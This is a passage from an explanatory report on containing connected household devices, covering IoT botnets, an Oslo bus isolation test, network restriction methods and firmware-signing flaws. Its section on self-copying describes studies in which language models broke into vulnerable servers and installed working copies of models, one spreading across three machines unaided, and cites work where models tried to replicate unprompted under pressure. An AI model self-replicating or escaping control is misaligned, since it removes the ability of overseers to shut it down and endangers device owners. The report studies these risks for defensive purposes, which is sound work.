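Network operators can do more by redirecting a botnet's traffic. In December 2024, Germany's information security agency had large internet providers do this to an earlier version of BadBox, which cut up to 30,000 devices off from their controllers. HUMAN, Google and others later disrupted part of BadBox 2.0 in a similar way. The software stayed on the devices, so the FBI advised owners to consider disconnecting suspicious ones. Figures from HUMAN and Google don't show that the botnet shrank between March and July, though the two companies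 may have counted differently.

### Kimwolf gets behind the router

Aisuru began with routers, cameras and video recorders. XLab, the research lab of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, traced part of the botnet's growth to April 2025, when its operators broke into a server that distributed firmware for Totolink routers. Owners who installed an update from that server could also receive the botnet's software.

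Kimwolf, which CyberScoop calls an Android variant of Aisuru, grew faster. ThaiCERT's *New "Kimwolf" Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) reports that XLab counted more than 1.8 million infected devices in December 2025. A few weeks later, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) put the total above 2 million and reported that two-thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Synthient, which tracks proxy networks, saw about 12 million internet addresses a week, mainly in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. A home's internet address changes often, so one box can account for several.

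The same article reports that 67% of the devices had a debugging service that was on by default and required no login. The lawnmower had a similar open service, but here a home router should have kept strangers from reaching it. Kimwolf got around the router through residential proxies, services that send their customers' traffic through ordinary homes. These services run software on a device inside the home and should stop customers from reaching the other devices there, but some did not. OODA Loop's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports that one proxy company, IPIDEA, issued a patch. Many of the TV boxes may have come with proxy software already installed. An owner who relies on the router to isolate a robot therefore also relies on every other device in the home, even a $55 TV box, not to let strangers onto the network.

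Kimwolf's operators used the boxes to attack websites and to relay traffic for advertising fraud and account takeover attempts. They also sold access to other criminals. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* covers Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly 30 times the largest of Mirai's. Spread over 2 million devices, that is 15 megabits per second each, which many home connections can send without the owner noticing.

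Counts of Kimwolf's attacks differ widely. ThaiCERT reports 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025, while the Justice Department alleges more than 25,000 over the botnet's life. The larger figure probably includes every instruction the servers sent, and the smaller one only separate orders to attack.

### Seizing the servers

Network operators acted against Kimwolf before the police did. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) mentions the work of Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network operator Lumen. The team said in January 2026 that it had blocked traffic to more than 550 control servers behind Aisuru and Kimwolf since October. The botnets' operators kept setting up new servers, and Kimwolf passed 2 million devices during the same months.

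On 19 March 2026, the Justice Department announced that investigators had seized internet domains and virtual servers used by all four botnets, while police in Germany and Canada acted against the people running them. About 20 companies and other organisations helped. One of them, Akamai, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf had between 1 million and 4 million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

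This operation stopped the controllers from sending commands, but the announcement doesn't mention removing software from any device or closing the debugging service. A TV box that Kimwolf could infect in February was probably still open to other attackers in April. Many such boxes have no recognisable maker who could send a fix, and owners would have little reason to trust the update channel if a fix did arrive.

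There is some evidence that other attackers filled the gap. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* ("Eliminating the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets did not improve the situation with DDoS attacks", 2026, in Russian) gives the view of StormWall, which sells protection against these attacks. StormWall therefore has a commercial reason to stress that they continue, and its view covers only Russia. Still, the result would not be surprising, because the largest botnets are several times the size of Mirai even after ten years of arrests and seizures.

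### What a weak device can do for a strong model

Mirai's program took up roughly 100 kilobytes, and almost any device with a processor and a network connection could run some version of it. An AI model with 7 billion parameters stored at four bits each is about 35,000 times as large. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, the Mirai program takes 0.04 seconds to send and the model takes about 23 minutes. A camera or router would not have enough room to store the model.

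Kimwolf's TV boxes were valuable because they had home internet addresses and carried out their operators' commands. A model running on a server could use such devices in the same way, to hide the source of its traffic or view a camera's feed. It might not need to hijack them, since Kimwolf's operators sold access to anyone who paid.

In that arrangement, investigators who find the server running the model can switch it off, as they did with the botnets' control servers, and the boxes then stop receiving commands. A model that ran on the devices themselves would not have this weakness.

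In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, tested whether cheap devices could together host a useful model. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report the results in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The team ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory, which was too little to hold the whole model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

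In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that the model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. At that speed, an agent that had to write 50,000 tokens to finish a job would need about a day and a half. The boxes in a botnet would also be in different homes, with slower links between them, and some would drop out whenever an owner unplugged a television.

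Even a very large botnet would be poorly suited to running the model. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies and produce a total of about 52,000 tokens a second. A few dozen data-centre processors could probably match that. A criminal or a model that needed computing power would do better to rent or steal a handful of servers. Household devices are attractive because nobody can shut them all down in one place.

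A single cheap device can host a much smaller model. Saxton put the 768 MB, 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on the 4 GB computer that controls his home's lights. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules and correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model like this might cause trouble by mistake, but it is far from able to break into a neighbour's router.

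### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills that a model would need to spread by itself. Its tasks cover obtaining model weights and computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

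RepliBench tests each skill separately, so its scores make models seem closer to copying themselves in practice than they are. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In a second benchmark, *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty keeping track of what they had already done.

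By May 2026, models could complete the whole sequence against easy targets. In the Palisade Research study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT also copied Qwen's weights, because their own are secret.

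| Model doing the copying | Release or size | Working copy, when the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. The larger Qwen model declined 77 of 124 attempts, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. Refusals offer little protection, though, because they were inconsistent and anyone who downloads an open model can train it not to refuse.

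In a separate run, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model spread from one machine to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. Each copy carried out the next break-in, a step that no public test of a robot worm has reached.

Several stronger models came out between May and December 2026, so the table probably understates what the best models can now do. Model size matters more for household devices. Zhou and Freeman estimated from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2, a larger open model from China, by the end of 2026. In their test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 40% to over 95%. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many individual steps but made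 mistakes when combining them.

Two other results suggest how small models might improve. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. These models worked out for themselves how to handle some unfamiliar kinds of device, whereas a conventional botnet program can handle only the kinds its author prepared it for.

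### From test machines to homes

Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, notes that the team had removed some security steps. The conditions differed from those in a home in several ways.

| | Air and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman | Household devices |
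|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Servers with at least 80 GB of graphics memory | Eight cloud computers imitating Android devices | Cameras, routers and TV boxes, often with 4 GB of memory or less |
| Protection | One easy flaw and no further defences | No login | Varies from none to regular updates and a strong login |
| Finding a target | The instructions named it | The model searched a small network | Usually behind a home router |

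Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test it.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The last point is the least persuasive, because about two-thirds of the devices Kimwolf infected required no login either. That share covers only infected devices, so it can't be applied to all household devices, but it means that more than a million real machines required no login, like those in the test.

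Kurtzer's point about instructions matters more for a model acting on its own than for one released by a criminal. A criminal who released a self-copying model would tell it to spread, just as the researchers did. But a test that orders a model to copy itself measures only whether it can, not whether it would try without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025. However, Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. Whether models try seems to depend heavily on the situation researchers put them in.

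In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems, which is largely right for the devices themselves. A unique password, a closed debugging service and a supplier who doesn't install malware would stop a self-copying model from using the same openings as Mirai, Kimwolf and BadBox. The response to an infection would have to change more, because police could not end the outbreak by seizing a control server or arresting its operator.

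Anthropic expects the number of devices infected by such a model to double every few days, which is slow for a computer worm but not for a botnet. If the number doubled every three days without interruption, it would grow from one to 2 million in about nine weeks, whereas Kimwolf took several months. Real growth would slow as the model ran out of open devices, and network operators might notice many homes transferring files of several gigabytes.

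Of all household devices, humanoid robots have the hardware closest to that of the servers in these tests. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which would fit in the 128 GB that NEO's computer appears to have. It would run several times more slowly than on a data-centre processor, but far faster than on 15 television boxes. Very few homes have such robots yet, so a worm that needed them would have few machines to infect. No published test has tried to copy a language model onto one.

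## Cutting the connection: Oslo's test of connected buses

Police and internet providers cut botnets off from their controllers only after the malware had spread to huge numbers of devices. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, looked at whether an operator could cut a vehicle off from its maker in advance. The buses had human drivers, and nobody put an AI model on them. But the owner of a home robot would also need to find out which connections reach its critical parts and what stops working without them.

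### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a test of a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The testers drove both into a disused mine west of Oslo to block external signals (Fortune, 2025) and called the project Lion Cage.

Neither bus had cameras connected to the internet, so Ruter saw no risk of either sending out pictures or video. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. This connection also gave Yutong access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

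Ruter did not claim that Yutong could steer the bus, and its statement doesn't describe anyone stopping one remotely. ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence of misuse. This is reassuring about the bus tested in the mine, but testing one new vehicle could reveal little about the hundreds already on the road.

Experts also found flaws in a Chinese software-update platform that lists Yutong as a customer. The provider has fixed them. Ruter doesn't say whether an intruder could have used the flaws to reach a bus, but they show that the maker may not be the only one with access to its update channel.

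The Yutong's systems were not closely integrated, and only one route led from outside to the critical functions, so the bus was easy to isolate. Ruter said it was introducing ways to isolate the bus and delay incoming signals, so that it could examine updates before they arrived. It was also developing locally controlled firewalls and planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. It expected later generations of buses, with more driver assistance, to be harder to secure.

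It is unclear how much Ruter could learn by delaying an update. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write in *ITS Norway mener* that makers encrypt their update process and treat it as intellectual property. Unless Ruter can decrypt an update, it may see only the sender, the size and the time of arrival. It could still hold back updates during a crisis, but that would also delay urgent repairs.

*Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, objected that Ruter had compared the Yutong with an old bus that had no online features, when it could have chosen a modern European one. This is a fair criticism of using the test to show that Chinese buses are riskier, since Mercedes' new eIntouro also receives updates over the air. But the choice of comparison doesn't change what Ruter found on the Yutong.

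### The SIM card nobody removed

Ruter's statement doesn't mention removing the SIM card, although press coverage soon presented this as the solution. Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* said Norwegian investigators had concluded that removing the card would block remote deactivation but also disable other essential connected services.

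Ten months after Ruter published its results, Tjomsland, a member of the Lion Cage project, and Breivik, of the transport-technology association ITS Norway, corrected this account, saying that nobody had demonstrated SIM removal during the test. The project had only suggested isolating or disconnecting the whole communications module, which contains the SIM, as a possible defence against incoming data. They expected tests of SIM removal in autumn 2026 and warned that removing the SIM would not be so simple.

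A modern vehicle can also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite, none of which needs a SIM card. An eSIM, which does the same job as a removable card, can be hidden on a microchip. Breivik and Tjomsland write about connected vehicles in general and don't report finding a hidden eSIM in the Yutong. Ruter may therefore be right that its bus had only one route to the critical functions, but an operator would have to check every new model.

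### Yutong's reply

Yutong said its European vehicles do not support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking. routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) adds that operators can remotely control comfort functions, such as warming the bus before a journey. According to Nahverkehrspraxis, Yutong also said it notifies customers of each update and installs updates only after they agree.

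The first denial doesn't contradict Ruter, whose concern was the battery and power supply, because a bus without power stops no matter who controls its brakes. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* cites a report that Yutong went further and called remote intervention technically impossible. That claim does conflict with Ruter's conclusion, and neither side has published a demonstration that would settle the disagreement.

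Customer consent is a strong safeguard only if the bus itself checks for it. If Yutong's server records the customer's agreement and then releases the update, anyone who controls the server may be able to release an update without that agreement. Yutong doesn't explain in its published replies whether the bus or the server checks for consent.

Pelican, Yutong's UK dealer, said worried operators could unplug the SIM card without affecting how the bus drives. This is consistent with the warning about lost services, because a bus can drive normally without remote diagnostics.

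Yutong's buses in Britain already operate without remote updates. Pelican said in November 2025 that staff now install software only in person and with the operator's written permission. The transport secretary has confirmed that updates take place in a workshop or garage, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses are Yutongs, so the practice is in use on a fair scale. Installing updates in person prevents anyone from changing the whole fleet overnight, but technicians still install software written by the maker.

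### Questionnaires and purchasing rules

In Denmark, the transport authority Movia had 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong. Its chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, said that any electric vehicle whose software has web access could be deactivated remotely. The Danish civil protection agency had recorded no such case. By November 2025, Movia was reviewing its own and its bus operators' assessments of the risk, according to *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a note from Copenhagen's finance administration (Økonomiforvaltningen).

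In September 2026, Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY that gave it no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong's answers matched 100% of the criteria for software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents, so the score is based on what Yutong says it does. EY tested no buses, and Movia did not repeat the Norwegian test. Eleven days after the release, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia would tighten its security in response to the Norwegian test.

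Movia estimated in August 2025 that buying European electric buses instead of Chinese ones would cost 13 million to 26 million kroner more a year. Singapore ordered 100 more electric buses from a Yutong consortium. Its transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it that the existing buses could not receive remote commands, and that independent technical assessments were under way.

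Norway's government has concentrated on purchasing, partly because it doesn't yet know which technical measures work. *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet), acknowledges that the weaknesses could affect all types of modern bus. It considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese vehicle brands unlikely, but still proposes that a substantial share of buses come from countries Norway cooperates with on security, and that buyers spread orders among several makers. Where necessary, buyers could get an exemption from the zero-emission rule for new city buses.

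Buying buses from several makers can contain an attack without cutting any connections, because each maker's update channel reaches only part of the fleet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses, or about 22%, were made in China. Even if all 305 shared one update channel, someone who controlled it could not use it to stop the other 78%. The road authority expects the share of buses from countries outside Norway's security partnerships to reach about 60% nationally by 2033 if nothing changes. Buying from more makers also gives intruders more update channels to try, so an attack on part of the fleet might become more likely even as the largest possible attack became smaller.

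### Degrees of isolation

Home owners have a similar choice of measures, although few can take a robot into a mine.

| Measure | What it blocks | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate home network | Direct contact with computers and locks on the main network | Internet traffic and other devices on the separate network | The phone may not find the device locally |
| List of permitted destinations | Servers that are not on the list | Anything a permitted server passes on | Features can fail when the maker changes servers |
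| Local-only control | Internet traffic through the router | Commands from a phone or computer at home | Cloud AI, control from elsewhere and automatic updates |
| Removed radios | Every link that used those radios | Other radios and cables | Depends on the radio |
| Full disconnection | All links, including cables | Whatever the device does by itself | All remote functions, with updates only by hand |

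Owners often need to combine these measures, because one can leave open a connection that another closes. A robot vacuum under local-only control may still accept Bluetooth commands from the pavement, and one without Bluetooth may still exchange data with a server abroad.

A separate network also protects less if the owner puts every smart device on it, because the devices may be able to reach each other. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied local traffic in a laboratory home with 93 devices. It found devices that exposed sensitive information to the local network, and phone apps that passed some of it to outside servers. A device with no internet access may therefore still leak data through an app on a phone that is online.

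The first three measures usually depend on the home router, which may have security flaws of its own.

### Asking the maker for a list

Writing a list of permitted destinations by hand is tedious, and an owner may not know which servers a device needs. With Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), the device's maker writes the list instead. Lear, Droms and Romascanu set out the method in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (2019), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard also known as RFC 8520.

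When a device joins the network, it announces a web address. A program called a MUD manager, which may run on the router, downloads a file from that address and checks the maker's signature on it. The file lists the incoming and outgoing connections the device needs. The manager turns this list into rules for the router, which blocks everything else. A vacuum's file might allow connections to its message broker and update server but not to the family's laptops. A file can also refer to a group of devices, such as others from the same maker.

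MUD would have helped against Mirai. A camera restricted to its maker's servers could not have helped flood Dyn with traffic unless the malware also bypassed the router's rules. MUD would not have protected the DJI and Shark vacuums, because any workable list of allowed connections would have had to include the makers' own cloud services.

The method has weaknesses for containing a misbehaving device. Some devices announce their MUD address in an ordinary network message, and a malicious program could change the address to claim another product's permissions. Putting the address in a signed certificate makes this harder. The maker also decides what the list contains, so the list can include servers that collect telemetry or serve advertisements.

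MUD suits devices with a few fixed purposes. A light bulb needs to contact very few destinations, but a home robot whose AI agent searches the web might need to contact almost any. The robot's maker would have to either allow so many destinations that the restriction blocked little, or route the searches through one server that could itself pass on harmful instructions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) with industry partners and published the results in *Securing Small-Business and Home Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (2021). They built four versions, using equipment from companies including Cisco and CableLabs, along with NIST's own open-source software. The systems could retrieve the MUD files and enforce their rules by allowing approved connections and blocking others. Few products on sale supported MUD, so many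 of the test devices were development boards. The trial therefore showed that the mechanism works, but not that ordinary manufacturers would write accurate files or keep them up to date.

Owners can create a MUD file without waiting for the device's maker. *Clear as MUD* (Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that generates the file from a recording of a device's traffic, and applies it to 28 consumer devices. The recording may miss an update server that the device contacts once a month, and if the device is already infected, the file may list the intruder's server as normal.

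### How much can an owner block?

In *Blocking Without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) blocked devices' internet destinations and used automated tests to see whether each device still did its job. Of 31 devices, 16 had at least one destination that the researchers could block without breaking the device, and one device had 11. The devices needed none of the third-party destinations the researchers observed, meaning those that belonged neither to the maker nor to a company providing it with a service such as cloud hosting.

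The other 15 devices had no destination that could be blocked safely. Even for the 16 that did, blocking the unnecessary destinations usually left a connection to the maker or its cloud provider, the most likely source of a harmful command or update. This kind of blocking therefore protects privacy better than it contains a device. A server that delivers security fixes can also look unnecessary in tests of everyday functions.

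A later study, *IoT Bricks Over v6* (Hu, Dubois and Choffnes, 2024), gives an indirect idea of what a more drastic cut would break. It tested 93 household devices on a network that offered only IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Only 20.4% sent data to the internet over IPv6, and only eight (8.6%) still worked. The study was about IPv6 support, not containment, and the change also disrupted communication inside the home, so an owner who blocked only the internet might lose less. Still, 85 of the 93 devices failed without their usual connections, which suggests that manufacturers have not prepared most of them for isolation.

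### Why a slow connection still carries commands

An owner can limit a connection's speed instead of blocking it. If the router limits a robot to 200 kilobits a second, the robot can transfer up to 2.16 GB a day, and a 10-kilobyte command takes only 0.4 seconds.

| Transfer | Size | Time at 200 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 10 KB | 0.4 seconds |
| Mirai's program | About 100 KB | 4 seconds |
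| A large firmware update | 500 MB | 5.6 hours |
| A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 39 hours |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 54 GB | 25 days |

The limit slows bulk copying and barely affects commands. Uploading a model would take 39 hours with the limit and 23 minutes without it. The upload could still finish over a weekend, but someone would have much longer to notice it. If a program could split the file among ten devices, each with its own limit, the upload would take under four hours. A limit on the whole group would prevent that.

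Eavesdropping on sound would still be easy, because speech needs far less than 200 kilobits a second. Attacks that depend on sending large amounts of traffic would be weakened more. Two million devices each sending 200 kilobits a second could produce 0.4 terabits a second, compared with about 30 terabits a second in the largest attacks by Kimwolf and the related botnets.

An owner could set the limit much lower, for example at the roughly 2,500 bits a second that Unitree's G1 sent to its main server during Alias's recording. At that rate, copying the 3.5 GB model would take about 130 days, but a 100-byte command would arrive in a third of a second. The 500 MB update would take more than 18 days, so the owner would have to lift the limit for updates and trust that the larger transfer was in fact an update.

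### What cutting the connection can't do

Connections also have benefits that operators don't want to lose. Breivik and Tjomsland note that transport companies want a bus's data so they can predict faults and offer passengers better services, and that remote updates let them update the bus without taking it to a workshop. Cutting a home device's connection can disable it completely, as Moxie's owners found when its servers were due to close. Disconnection can also leave a known security flaw unpatched for years, which matters if the device later goes back online or still accepts commands from nearby.

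A router also cannot restrict traffic that doesn't pass through it, such as Bluetooth commands or the data from the Hookii lawnmower's mobile modem. Owners may not be able to remove those radios, because makers often put several on one chip or make the product impossible to set up without them.

Even fully disconnecting from the network doesn't limit what an embedded model can do with the robot's motors. Limiting that requires physical measures, such as weaker motors or a switch that cuts their power.

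Robots that need occasional repairs could stay disconnected and have a technician install software updates in person, as workshops do for Yutong buses in Britain. The technician would then have to rely on firmware signing to know that the file is genuine.

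## Firmware signing: a leaked key and a flaw in a security chip design

A technician who updates a disconnected robot from a memory stick can't rely on a checksum to show that the file is genuine. A simple checksum adds up all the bytes in the file and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. If a bad cable garbles one byte, the total no longer matches and the robot rejects the file. But the calculation uses no secret, so someone who inserts malicious code can work out the new total and attach it. The two robots with unsigned firmware in the March 2026 study had no better protection than a checksum.

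### How a device checks a signature

To sign firmware, the maker passes it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The maker then combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

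RSA, a signature scheme, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the firmware's hash is 4. The maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The device calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the file it received. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. Making a new one requires the private key, which anyone can work out by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of 2,048 bits or more, and no publicly known method can factor them in a practical time.

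An intruder who could replace the public key on a device could make it accept firmware signed with their own key. Makers therefore put the public key, or a hash of it, in read-only memory (ROM) or in fuses, tiny parts of a chip that can be changed only once. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open design for the component that anchors verified boot in data-centre chips. It extends the chain of checks that starts from ROM by having each stage also record the hash of the next one before running it.

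The recorded hashes also make attestation possible. The chip signs a report of the software it started with a key unique to that chip, and a server can compare the report with the expected hashes. A robot maker could use attestation to keep robots with altered software off its message broker.

Old firmware keeps its valid signature after someone discovers a flaw in it, so an intruder could install last year's version and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the device compares the version number in the signed file with a minimum stored in its fuses and rejects anything older. The maker can raise the minimum but never lower it, so an owner can't reinstall a version below it, even if an update removed a feature.

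### The test keys that makers forgot to replace

Signing also depends on the private key staying secret, which it did not for hundreds of computer models. Most PCs and servers start with UEFI firmware, whose Secure Boot feature checks signatures on start-up software. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that whoever holds the private half of the top key, called the Platform Key, can add further keys that control what software may start.

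American Megatrends (AMI), one of the three main suppliers of UEFI development kits, gave its customers test keys, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Device makers were supposed to replace the keys before selling their devices, but SecurityWeek reports that several major makers did not. Secure Boot accepted the keys anyway, because nothing automatically checked the label.

One of the private keys leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022, according to TechSpot. Its passcode was too weak to protect it. Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) reports that the leak went largely unnoticed until January 2023, when the security firm Binarly found it while investigating another incident.

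Binarly published its findings in July 2024 under the name PKfail. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 products with untrusted test keys. Binarly later counted 972 models, about 490 of which accepted the leaked key. The other test keys had not necessarily leaked, but a key that a supplier gives to many customers is hardly secret. The German magazine c't had reported the fault in individual mini PCs months before Binarly published its findings, according to heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot*.

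Someone with the leaked key and access to an affected machine could sign malicious start-up software, which would run with the highest privileges and might survive a reinstallation of the operating system. CERT's note does not mention any attack that used the key.

Each machine needed its own repair, either a firmware update from its maker or a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaced the test key. Supermicro said its latest firmware fixed the problem, while Intel said it no longer supported the affected products. When CERT last revised its note, in January 2025, nine of the 15 companies listed, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, still had an unknown status. Phoenix, a competitor of AMI, told CERT that at least one customer of every independent firmware supplier had at some time failed to replace test keys.

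PKfail affected PCs and servers, but robot makers also build on their suppliers' sample software and could make the same mistake. An ordinary test would miss it because a robot that trusts a leaked test key would still reject unsigned firmware. A laboratory therefore has to find out which keys the robot accepts and who holds them.

### Claude and the Caliptra flaw

Keeping a signing key secret doesn't help if the code that checks signatures has a flaw. Anthropic's Claude models found such a flaw in the security chip design Caliptra during research on logic errors that the company presented on 2 December. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) traces such errors to broken implicit rules, such as the rule for start-up code that a chip must load the same firmware it checked.

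The Caliptra flaw broke that rule. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* ("Linux, there are questions for your inspector", in Russian), identifies it as CVE-2026-11835. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), Caliptra's ROM did not check that new firmware was in the memory reserved for it. If the firmware was somewhere less protected, another processor on the chip could change it between the signature check and loading. Attestation would still report the original firmware's hash, so a server relying on attestation would not detect the change.

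The attacker first had to control the firmware of that other processor, so the flaw would have been of little use to an outsider attacking over the internet. The Caliptra project rated it as medium severity, at 5.6 out of 10. For containment, the flaw is more serious than its rating, because the threat is a program already running inside the device.

Modern Robotics reported in December that the flaw was "now patched", and Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM version 2.1.2 as unaffected. This fixes the design, but a chip's ROM is part of the silicon, so any finished chip with version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 will probably keep the faulty code. The chip's maker could still reduce the risk by protecting the other processor, whose firmware can be updated.

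A Caliptra flaw published in June 2026 had a higher severity score, 7.2, but was easier to repair. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes how Caliptra mishandled a result, which let firmware skip verification during an update without a restart. The error was in Caliptra's updatable firmware, so a maker could fix it on chips already in use.

Caliptra has had more outside scrutiny than most start-up code. Its design is public, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers a security assessment of version 0.9 that Microsoft commissioned. That assessment could not have caught the flaw Claude found, because the flaw affects a mode introduced in version 2. Caliptra is meant for data centres. The start-up code in household robots is often closed, so outsiders have probably examined it less than Caliptra.

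Anthropic's tests suggest how makers could look for such flaws. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found more of the 21 known errors when researchers told it which rule each one broke. The number it found by reviewing the code rose from 11 to 20, and the number it found by trying to prove the code correct rose from 8 to 21. Start-up code has relatively few rules, and its designers can write them down, though attackers can do the same if the design is open.

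### What a valid signature does not prove

Firmware with a valid signature can still contain serious mistakes. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Manufacturers had presumably spent years signing firmware that contained it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw can be used to bypass Secure Boot, so properly signed firmware could undermine the signature checks that come after it in the boot process. Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

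Verified boot checks software as it starts, so it doesn't prevent an intruder from taking over a running device without altering its stored firmware. Mirai, for example, ran only from working memory. On a Linux robot, a program might also exploit a flaw in the kernel. Antipov reports that Claude found more than a hundred errors in the part of Linux that checks certain small programs before the kernel runs them. One of these errors, present since 2020, let a local program gain higher privileges.

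Software with a genuine signature can also be unsafe without an intruder's involvement. The Waymo software that could drive a car into a construction zone came from Waymo itself, so a signature on it would have been genuine.

### Signing the model as well

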